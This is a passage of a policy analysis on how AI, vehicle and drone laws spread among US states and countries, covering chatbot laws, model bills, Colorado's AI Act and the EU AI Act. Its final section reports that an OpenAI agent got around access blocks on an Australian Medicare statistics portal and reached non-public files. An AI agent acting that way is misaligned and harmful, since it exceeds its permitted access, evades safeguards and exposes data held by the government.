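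Incidents probably helped these laws pass. Lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots received wide publicity, and all 12 laws require companies to respond when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Mass shootings led to looser gun laws under Republican legislatures because the parties already disagreed about guns. The parties had no fixed positions on chatbots, and protecting children appeals to both. President Trump also exempted child safety, among other subjects, when he ordered federal challenges to state AI laws in December 2025.

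Only 32 percent of AI laws passed in 2025, and 31 percent of those passed in the first half of 2026, had sponsors from both parties. According to a 2025 Brookings count reported by the business news site PYMNTS, Democrats had introduced 173 AI bills and Republicans 84. Democratic bills more often dealt with AI governance in general, while Republican ones targeted specific uses.

Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination have fared worst. No state passed any in 2025, and Colorado cut back its own in 2026. So far, only Democratic legislatures have passed frontier AI laws.

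### Whether state laws are becoming more alike

Hayden, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that focuses on marriage and children, argues that the states are approaching a consensus on AI. The White House, by contrast, has defended federal preemption by saying that they are going in 50 different directions. Hayden sorted 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 by subject and found that many states had acted on the same concerns, including transparency, safety and human control over important decisions. Only 33 of the laws, from 12 states, specifically regulated companies that develop or use AI.

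CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reached the opposite conclusion in December, warning that companies face different definitions, duties and enforcement standards in each state. Both have an interest in the answer, since Hayden wants any federal law to leave room for stronger state protections for children and CCIA wants a single national approach.

They also measure different things. Hayden's categories show that states legislate on the same subjects, but they don't show that the content of the laws is converging. The 12 companion chatbot laws allow a rough test of convergence. They form 66 pairs, and a pair matches on a feature if both laws have it or both lack it. The table compares the pairs on seven features described by Tobey and colleagues.

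| Feature | Laws that have it | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Users must be told that they are talking to AI | 12 | 100% |
| Response to suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 12 | 100% |
| Exemption for business or other narrow uses | 11 | 83% |
| Extra protections for minors | 10 | 70% |
| Duty to estimate users' ages | 2 | 70% |
| Further steps for users in repeated or severe crisis | 3 | 59% |
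| Covers any bot that simulates human conversation | 5 | 47% |

On average, pairs of laws agree on 76 percent of the features. California's and New York's original laws agreed on six of the seven, or 86 percent, differing only on extra protections for minors. The laws have become slightly less alike as more states have passed them. One early pair is a weak baseline, and the test counts minor and major features equally. But the result fits Brennen's observation that most of the new laws build on California's and New York's. Later states kept the two central duties and added different rules.

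Some additions are large. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways, while most states only require reasonable precautions. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight, though the two laws that require age estimation come from Democratic Colorado and Republican Georgia.

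There is better evidence that states are converging on the same type of rule. The Future of Privacy Forum found that in 2025 legislators moved away from broad frameworks like Colorado's toward narrower laws that require disclosure. Jacobson and colleagues had found that such laws attracted votes from both parties in earlier years. Colorado's retreat also brought it closer to the other states.

California is still moving ahead of other states. In 2026, its legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. That September, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) noted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state had such a ban.

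## Model bills on automated decisions and Colorado's AI law

Employers use software to rank job applicants, and lenders and insurers use it to help decide whom to accept and what to charge. Companies, civil rights groups and legislators have written model bills on these automated decisions, hoping many states would pass them. Colorado passed the first broad law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in 2026, before the original had taken effect.

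### Three templates and 1,804 bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, searched for copies of three model bills. Their study, a joint project of the ACLU and Brown University, covers 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. The three templates come from very different groups:

- Workday, which sells human resources software, wrote a draft requiring companies to assess the effects of automated tools. It covers a tool only if it is the "controlling factor" in an important decision, such as whom to hire.
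- The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published its Online Civil Rights Act in December 2023. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law describes it as a response to the risks that algorithms pose to privacy and of discrimination. The NAACP and other civil rights groups endorsed it.
- The business-backed group ALEC finished its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024.

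The researchers' software splits the texts into sentences and ignores any with fewer than 10 words. For each sentence in a model bill, it finds the closest passage in a legislator's bill. It then counts the characters an editor would have to delete and insert to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (deletions + insertions) / (total characters in both)

A score of at least 80 percent is a match, and a bill is "highly similar" to a template if at least 10 of the template's sentences have matches. Here is an invented pair:

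- The tool must be a controlling factor in making a consequential decision.
- The tool must be a substantial factor in making a consequential decision.

Each sentence has 12 words and 73 characters, including spaces. Changing "controlling" to "substantial" keeps three letters (n, t and i) and takes eight deletions and eight insertions. The similarity is 1 − 16/146, or 89 percent, so the sentences match. But the sentence with "substantial" would probably cover much more software, because a tool can have a substantial influence on a decision without controlling it.

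The table gives the number of highly similar bills.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where legislators introduced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

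These add up to at most 25 bills (fewer if any matched two templates), or 1.4 percent of the 1,804. Most of the 1,804 concerned other subjects, such as deepfakes, schools or task forces, for which nobody would have used these templates. A fairer comparison is with the 319 bills that the researchers classed as consumer protection and system regulation. Even if all 21 matches with the Workday and Lawyers' Committee texts were in that group, they would make up only about 7 percent of it.

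### Copying that the count misses

The matching rule compares wording, so it misses paraphrases. Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility (2025) separately compared bills by their provisions, dividing the number that a bill and a model bill shared by the number found in either. Many bills were closer to one model bill than to the others. This method can detect paraphrases, but two drafters may also choose the same provisions independently.

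Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each bill, so they would miss copied text that legislators had since removed. They also trimmed the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, keeping on average 23 percent of the text. One or both choices may explain why Connecticut's SB 2 fell short of their threshold, even though a news investigation had found that it contained key language almost identical to Workday's.

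The Communications Workers of America, a labor union that has written a rival template, warns legislators about what it calls "Workday Bills". Its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports them in at least 11 states, compared with six in the text study. The union opposes these bills, and its count may be higher because it includes looser resemblances.

Legislators could also copy texts other than the three templates. MultiState's *Employment & AI* says that many state bills on hiring follow a New York City law that requires disclosures and bias audits.

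The study also counts bills rather than laws. None of the six Workday-style bills that reporters identified in early 2024 appears to have become law, whereas the model bills that Hansen and colleagues studied did lead to adoptions.

### Which text came first

Four bills from 2023 match the Lawyers' Committee's template, although the group did not publish it until December of that year. The bills and the template may both have drawn on a federal privacy bill that the Lawyers' Committee endorsed in 2022 (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Privacy Legislation and Regulation*). Congress didn't pass that bill, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, turned it into a model for states. EPIC testified to Maryland legislators in February 2023 and encouraged them to use the model (EPIC, 2023). Legislators may also have added the matching language after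 December 2023, since some legislatures carry bills over into a second year.

There are signs that copying between Workday's draft and legislators' bills went in both directions. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on automated decisions, AB 331, in January 2023. That June, Workday (2023) called it "a promising benchmark" because it covered only tools that were the controlling factor in a decision. Bauer-Kahan introduced a new version, AB 2930, in February 2024, and Workday said it had contributed. The company may have taken its central idea from a legislator and then helped spread it to others. Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the 2023 bills influenced Workday's draft or the reverse.

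The two 2024 bills that match ALEC's template may also have come before it, since most legislatures had ended their regular sessions by the time the template appeared in August 2024.

### How Workday's draft reached the states

In October 2023, Workday lobbyist Chandler Morse told Maryland lawmakers that he was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found that legislators in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington introduced bills resembling the company's confidential draft. All six appeared between January 8 and February 15, 2024.

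The draft spread partly through direct contact. Connecticut Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, said he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Washington Representative Clyde Shavers worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies and also spoke to a California legislator who was introducing a similar one. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI rules in Illinois or Rhode Island, so legislators there may have got the text from colleagues in other states. In Maryland, Morse's lobbying had produced no bill by March.

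These accounts are unusually direct evidence of diffusion because legislators described whom they had consulted. They also show that a map of adopters can mislead, because the sponsors in Connecticut and Washington were hearing from the same company even though their states are on opposite coasts.

Critics mainly objected to the "controlling factor" test. An employer could let software reject most applicants and still say that a person made the final decision. The draft required companies to assess their own tools but not to hire independent auditors, so an outsider would have trouble disproving that claim. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the test "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions made by software from those made by an informed person who uses the software's advice and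 remains accountable.

### Why matches with Workday's draft fell

The number of highly similar bills fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition contributed, though the ACLU was one of the critics and so had an interest in finding that criticism worked. The Record published its investigation in March 2024, when worker advocates were already promoting alternatives. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Bills Push AI Worker Bias Guardrails Past NYC Law* (2024) reported that these advocates saw two New York bills as filling gaps in "vendor-backed proposals" elsewhere.

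The numbers are too small to establish a decline. If each of the six bills from those two years had been equally likely to fall in either, the chance of one or none falling in 2025 would have been

(1 + 6) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.11

The 2025 data also stop in April, although legislators introduce many of their bills before then.

Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reported that Workday had also stopped endorsing AB 2930 because of amendments and would support it only if legislators changed it again. The Future of Privacy Forum found that lawmakers were turning to chatbots, health care and the most capable AI models. Some interest in automated decisions remained, however, since matches with the Lawyers' Committee's text rose from three to five. By then, legislators could also copy Colorado's law.

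### The legislators' working group

Colorado's law came out of an effort by legislators to write similar bills in many states. According to IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation*, Maroney got the idea while working on Connecticut's privacy law and talking to Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat working on Colorado's. By October 2024, their group had grown from about 60 lawmakers to more than 200 from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank funded mostly by the private sector, organized the meetings.

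The group let legislators learn from one another and gave outside organizations a way to advise them. A Workday executive presented the company's proposals to the group in March 2024. EPIC says it later urged members to ban algorithmic discrimination and let people sue. Both parties had seats on the steering committee.

In December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter that promised draft model bills for the 2025 sessions. IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* lists the signers, who include Lashrecse Aird, who had proposed Virginia's facial recognition limits, and Michael Moore, a sponsor of the Massachusetts robot bill. Some of these legislators therefore work on restrictions on several technologies, which could make those restrictions appear in the same states even if one law did not lead to another.

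The group soon became a political target. In February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) added a statement to its announcement of the group, saying it would end its support because of "misperceptions" about its own role. In April, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), demanded records of its work and linked it to AI bills in Colorado, Texas and Virginia. The forum had already denied any part in the Texas bill, whose Republican sponsor had worked with a conservative think tank.

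### Colorado's law and the bills like it

Maroney's group in Connecticut wrote SB 2 with lawmakers from Colorado and elsewhere. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, reports that the bill became the template for Colorado's SB 24-205. Connecticut's Senate approved SB 2 in April 2024, but industry opposition led Governor Ned Lamont to threaten a veto, and the bill failed. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 24-205 in May despite his reservations. Both states had Democratic governors and legislatures.

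The Colorado law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and the organizations using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The table shows what happened to similar proposals.

| State and year | Governor's party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 2024 | Democratic | Passed the Senate, then failed after a veto threat |
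| Virginia, 2025 | Republican | Passed the legislature, then vetoed |
| Texas, 2025 | Republican | Replaced by a much narrower law |
| New Mexico, 2025 | Democratic | Not enacted |
| Connecticut, 2026 | Democratic | Narrower law on employment decisions enacted |
| New York, 2026 | Democratic | Senator still seeking a bill in May |

Virginia came closest to copying Colorado. The Virginia legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24 (LexisNexis, 2025). Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025) called the bill "full of loopholes". A compromise meant to be acceptable in many states could therefore face industry opposition without strong support from the people who wanted regulation.

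### Two delays and a replacement

Colorado's law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session that August they postponed the start to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a work group of consumer advocates, hospitals, schools, businesses and investors. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) says the group unanimously backed a replacement in March 2026.

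Elon Musk's company x.AI had meanwhile sued to block the original law. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on April 27 a federal court stopped the state from enforcing it during the case. The state's attorney general had joined x.AI in asking for the pause. The legislature passed SB 26-189 by large majorities, and Polis signed it on May 14. Rodriguez, the 2024 law's main author, also sponsored its replacement.

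| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Covers a system that | is a substantial factor in a decision | materially influences a decision |
| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an unfavorable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
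| Human review | Right to appeal | Where commercially reasonable |

It is fair to call Colorado's replacement of its AI Act a retreat from the law's original purpose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) shows that legislators removed the duties to look for discrimination before it happens. State discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to discover the problem first. An applicant can ask for a person to review a rejection, but may have no way of knowing that the software rejects one group more often than another. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state instead moved its attention from the technology to its effects on people, who do keep most of their rights after an unfavorable decision.

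Businesses still want more time. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the start of companies' duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

### Whether Colorado's retreat discouraged other states

Craig Volden's research suggests that states avoid laws that have failed elsewhere. Colorado's law never operated, however, so other legislatures could learn only how much trouble it caused the politicians who passed it, not whether it reduced discrimination or drove companies away.

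The order of events also limits how much Colorado's retreat can explain. Connecticut's first bill failed in the same spring that Colorado passed its law. Youngkin's veto came five months before Colorado's first delay and more than a year before the repeal. Polis publicly expressed doubts when he signed the law, which may have warned other governors, but Lamont and Youngkin had their own reasons to listen to industry.

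One year without a follower is also not very surprising. If each of the other 49 states had the 5 percent chance of adoption that DellaVigna and Kim found for the average policy, the chance of no adoptions in 2025 would have been 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8 percent. Their average leaves out most policies that stalled, so the true chance of no adoptions was probably higher.

Federal pressure is another explanation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws and to the European Union's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. Both may have influenced Colorado and discouraged other states at the same time. But Trump's order against state AI laws came in December 2025, too late to explain the failures in Connecticut and Virginia.

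Maroney had also promoted privacy laws through a similar network of legislators. Kohler counts at least 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws by early 2025. Many of them copied Connecticut's version, which The Record describes as friendly to industry. The AI bills had much of the same organization behind them but met strong business opposition. This suggests that a network can spread a text quickly when industry accepts it, but much less easily when industry does not. Federal hostility to state AI laws may explain some of the difference after 2025.

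Connecticut's 2026 law is the clearest evidence that Colorado's repeal did not deter every other state. Governor Lamont signed SB 5 on May 27, 13 days after Governor Polis signed the repeal. Beginning in October 2027, the law covers employers whose automated tools are a "substantial factor" in hiring, promotion or firing, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*. Connecticut kept the phrase that Colorado had just abandoned, but limited the law to employment. In New York, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who served on the multistate group's steering committee, was also still pursuing a bill on high-risk AI, according to a 2026 New York State Senate hearing report.

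Colorado's new law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions both take effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Legislators will then be able to learn from how the rules work in practice, as well as from Colorado's political difficulties. If complaints and compliance costs in the two states turn out to be low, opponents elsewhere will find it harder to cite Colorado as a warning.

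## National laws on autonomous vehicles, drones and AI

Countries have nothing like Congress above them, so a higher authority rarely forces them to change their laws. The European Union (EU) is the main exception. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that an EU regulation binds people and companies in every member country without needing national laws to carry it out. United Nations bodies also write technical rules that countries can choose to apply.

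These shared rule-makers explain much of the similarity between national laws on vehicles and drones. AI has no worldwide rule-maker, so AI laws are a better test of whether parliaments copy one another. A few parliaments have copied parts of the EU's AI Act, usually with lighter duties and much smaller fines.

### Vehicle laws in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom

Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom each changed their laws on self-driving cars in stages. In 2017, Germany let drivers hand over control to the car as long as they stayed ready to take it back. In 2021, it allowed vehicles with no driver in approved areas. Japan passed laws for the same two steps in 2019 and 2022. The United Kingdom dealt with insurance first, in 2018, and passed its main law, the Automated Vehicles Act, in 2024. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

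| | Germany, 2021 | Japan, 2022 | United Kingdom, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves driverless operation | The federal vehicle authority and regional authorities | A prefecture's public safety commission | The national government |
| Who takes over the driver's duties | A "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely | A supervisor, on board or remote | A company that answers for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator |
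| Who pays first after a crash | The vehicle's keeper, through compulsory insurance | The vehicle's operator, through compulsory insurance | The insurer, which can then recover money from the manufacturer |

Traffic law in all three countries was written for a driver who could obey the police, report a crash and be held responsible. A country that allows driverless vehicles has to give those duties to someone else. Each parliament could have worked that out alone, so the similarity between their laws is a good candidate for what Braun and Gilardi call spurious diffusion.

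Some direct evidence also points to learning. The law commissions that prepared the British act took the idea of a responsible company, and initially the name for it, from Australia's National Transport Commission. A study that counted only nearby countries with laws in force would have missed this link, because Australia is far from Britain and had not yet enacted the idea.

Local governments have more say over driverless vehicles in Japan and the United Kingdom than in most American states that allow them. A Japanese commission must consult the mayors of the places where a service will run. A British company needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority to run a driverless service that resembles a taxi.

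### Shared technical rules for vehicles

The three countries' technical rules are much more alike than their traffic laws, because all three apply vehicle regulations written at the United Nations. Under a 1958 agreement, a country that applies one of these regulations must accept equipment that another participating country has approved under the same regulation. A manufacturer can therefore have a system tested in Germany and sell it in Japan without repeating the tests.

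UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, was the first regulation to cover a system that drives the car while the driver does something else. At first it allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometers per hour, on roads closed to pedestrians and with a barrier between opposing traffic. An amendment later raised the limit to 130 kilometers per hour and permitted lane changes. The regulation doesn't cover who pays after a crash or whether a driver may watch a film while the system is driving, so those rules still vary between countries.

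Germany and Japan led the drafting. Their large car industries wanted to sell the same system in many countries, so industry pressure probably helped produce a common rule. The United States has not joined the 1958 agreement. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the states decide whether the vehicles may drive themselves.

### One drone regulation for 27 countries

Until 2018, the EU left civil drones lighter than 150 kilograms to its member countries, and each wrote its own rules. A law that year gave the EU authority over civil drones of every weight. Its detailed regulation began to apply on December 31, 2020, and replaced the national rules with three categories:

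- Open flights need no permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within the pilot's sight and fly no higher than 120 meters.
- Specific flights carry more risk, such as those beyond the pilot's sight, and generally need authorization.
- Certified flights, such as those that carry passengers, face rules like those for crewed aircraft.

An operator who registers in one member country can fly in the others. National governments can still close areas to drones to protect safety, security, privacy or the environment.

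The change is a clear case of convergence without diffusion between the member countries. The 27 countries form 351 pairs, and the main rules became alike in every pair on the same day. A dyadic analysis could count many of those pairs as imitation, although the countries changed their rules because of one decision they took together.

The United Kingdom gives a rough idea of what happens when a country leaves a common rule-maker. It left the EU's single market on the day the EU's drone regulation began to apply. It kept the regulation as domestic law but has since begun to change it. Since January 2026, British pilots have had to pass a theory test to fly a drone of 100 grams or more, while the EU exempts most drones under 250 grams.

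The EU's aviation law excludes police flights, so police use of drones, the main subject of the American warrant laws, remains a matter for national law in Europe.

### Two forms of the Brussels effect

European rules can also spread to countries where the EU has no authority. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It closely resembles the California effect, which also depends on a large market.

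Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* distinguishes two ways EU rules spread to other countries. In de facto spread, companies follow EU rules everywhere because running one version of a product is simpler than running two. For example, many websites ask visitors outside Europe to consent to cookies. In de jure spread, other countries pass laws that resemble the EU's. De facto spread can lead to de jure spread, because multinational companies that already follow EU rules would rather other countries adopt similar rules than conflicting ones.

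A company's choice depends mostly on two costs. If it stays in the European market, it will sell one version worldwide when

*K* < *D*

where *K* is the cost of following the European rule outside Europe, including lost sales, and *D* is the cost of maintaining a separate version. Suppose a company sells hiring software, a second version would cost €5 million, and testing for bias outside Europe would cost €3 million. The company will test everywhere. But if the rule bans a feature that earns €50 million in other markets, it will remove the feature only in Europe. The de facto effect should therefore be stronger for testing and documentation than for bans.

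### The 2022 prediction and the evidence since

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written while the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure Brussels effects were likely for parts of the law. They expected the de facto effect especially among large American technology companies whose systems the EU would class as high-risk.

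The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was a strong precedent for laws spreading across borders. Brazil's data protection law, in force since 2020, drew heavily on it, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). Companies far from Europe also rewrote their privacy policies using its terms.

The de facto effect of the AI Act looks weaker so far. A Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies found that 47 percent of those citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU (reported in Euronews, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, 2026). The study described the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

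Even that may overstate it. The 47 percent is a share of the companies that cite the Act, not of all foreign companies. If four-fifths of the companies studied were foreign, a European company would still have been about 4.5 times as likely as a foreign one to cite the Act. A foreign company may also cite the Act because it sells in Europe, where it has to comply. The Brussels effect occurs only if the company also applies the rules to customers elsewhere, and a disclosure doesn't establish that.

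*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of the EU's AI Act in the privacy policies of companies that provide chatbots and similar models. The policies still used the GDPR's vocabulary, but the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Mistral, a French company, was the only one to refer to it explicitly, in a supplementary document. But privacy policies are not the most likely place to find AI safety rules, and the Act's duties for such models had applied for only a few months.

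The study's weak result is also consistent with the cost comparison for high-risk systems. The duties on these systems did not yet apply in Europe, so companies had little reason to adopt them elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung's central prediction about American companies therefore remains largely untested.

### Limits on biometric identification

The AI Act took effect on August 1, 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare the faces of passersby with a watch list. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions that member countries may adopt:

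- searching for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, as the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* sets out.

A member country that wants to use an exception must first pass its own law, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. If a parliament does nothing, the ban stays in place. In most American states, by contrast, police may use the technology until legislators restrict it.

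Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) stresses the difference between these live systems and searches of recorded images, which the Act permits but treats as high-risk. Most of the searches behind the known wrongful arrests in the United States compared a recorded picture with a database, so the ban on live identification would not have stopped them. The Act also bans building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview AI built its product.

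### Duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has also required companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document how each model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

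The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it. Regulators can also designate smaller models.

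A Code of Practice gives the details. It is not legally binding, but *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that it has almost the same force as a binding rule, because a company that ignores it can't be sure what other measures would comply with the law.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this code with American state bills, an international set of company pledges and a proposal by the AI developer Anthropic. All of them call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks found. The EU's rules cover more models than the American frontier AI laws and more kinds of harm, including violations of rights. CSIS notes that the bills that became law were those that mirrored what industry already did, so the shared duties may have come from the companies' own practices as much as from one government copying another.

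### What other countries copied

*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, argues that few countries have copied the Act. It named Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to the EU's approach. Canada's bill then lapsed when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. The table compares the Act with three laws passed in Asia and the Senate-approved version of Brazil's bill.

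| | EU | South Korea | Japan | Vietnam | Brazil (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2024 | December 2024 | May 2025 | December 2025 | Senate only, December 2024 |
| Banned uses | Yes | None | None | Short list, such as serious deception | Yes |
| Duties for risky uses | "High-risk" systems | "High-impact" systems | None | High-risk systems | High-risk systems |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
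| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None | Left to government decree | R$50 million or 2% of revenue |

South Korea kept the EU's idea of extra duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and health care, but left out the bans. The EU bans most live biometric identification by police, while South Korea lists biometric analysis in criminal investigations as a high-impact use, which is legal with conditions. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

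South Korea's rule for the most powerful AI models suggests that its drafters looked beyond Europe. Its safety duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. President Biden used the 10²⁶ figure in a 2023 executive order, and American state legislators have used it too. A law described as "modeled on the AI Act" can therefore have a second source that the description leaves out.

Japan's AI law copies almost nothing from other countries' laws. It sets up a national strategy that companies are asked to cooperate with. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it cannot fine anyone under the law.

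Vietnam's law is closer to the EU's. It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and high-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment, a check that they meet set requirements. Companies classify their own systems. Systems already in use got at least another year to comply.

Brazil's bill follows the EU's AI law most closely, including its ban on live biometric identification in public, but has wider exceptions. Police could use the technology to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, or to carry out an arrest warrant. The bill also goes further than the EU law in places, for example by banning autonomous weapons and requiring payment for copyrighted works used in training. CEPA reports that industry pressure weakened some rules for high-risk systems before the bill reached the lower house.

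The pattern resembles the spread of facial recognition rules among American states, where legislators adopted individual conditions rather than whole laws. Risk categories and labels, which cost companies relatively little, spread most, while bans and large fines spread least. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* instead interprets the Act as mostly a set of procedures that regulators can revise as they learn. On that view, its influence would appear as cooperation among regulators rather than copied text, and would be harder to measure.

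Party control seems to matter less among countries than among American states. South Korea's parliament passed its law by 260 votes to 1 during a bitter political crisis, and Britain's Labour government carried on with a vehicle law that the Conservatives had passed. These are only two cases. Parties in different countries are also hard to place on one scale, and DellaVigna and Kim's method has no simple equivalent here.

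Distance also explains little. Japan and South Korea are neighbors with similar economies and passed their AI laws five months apart, yet Japan's imposes none of the duties that South Korea's does. Brazil is far from Europe but has the closest copy of the European law. Its earlier privacy law may be part of the reason, since officials and lawyers already knew the European model from it.

### Europe's delay and the countries that followed

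The EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, policing and education now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices begin on August 2, 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to countries that were slow to set up their regulators.

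The same amendment banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people, and it gave the EU's AI Office more power over companies that develop general-purpose models. The EU relaxed the timetable for a broad framework while adding narrow bans. American legislators were similarly moving from broad rules on automated decisions to laws on particular harms.

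The European Commission's proposed delay cannot explain why South Korea and Japan passed milder laws, because both acted before the proposal. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law three weeks after the proposal, so the delay did not stop a bill already close to a vote. It may have discouraged countries at an earlier stage of legislating, but they also faced pressure from the Trump administration, which objects to European regulation of American technology companies.

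A more certain effect is on what legislatures can learn from each other. South Korea's duties for high-impact systems began in January 2026, nearly two years before the EU's equivalent. Parliaments that want to know whether such rules reduce harm or drive companies away will first have to look at South Korea, where the fines are small and the government has suspended them. Like Colorado's repealed law, the EU's rules so far offer more evidence about the politics of passing broad rules than about their results.

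### Britain and China

Britain and China had not passed a general AI law by December 2026. Britain has mostly left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance. In July 2024, the new Labour government promised to set requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not introduce a bill to do so in its first year.

China has written separate rules for different AI technologies. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and public generative AI services in 2023, and has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Its cabinet listed a comprehensive AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but dropped that wording in 2025. China would therefore be classified as a non-adopter in a count of general AI laws, although Chinese companies have faced binding AI rules for longer than European companies have.

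### Australia and the Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around the blocks on an Australian government website. It reached files, including some that were not public, in a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. In November, Australia announced plans for a regulator and binding duties for frontier AI companies.

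The government had decided to regulate AI before it knew about the breach, although White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes these plans as the government's response to it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommends against mandatory rules in an interim report |
| June 18, 2026 | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
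| July 15, 2026 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces mandatory AI standards and a new Office of AI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI tells the government about the breach |
| November 10, 2026 | The government announces six duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them |

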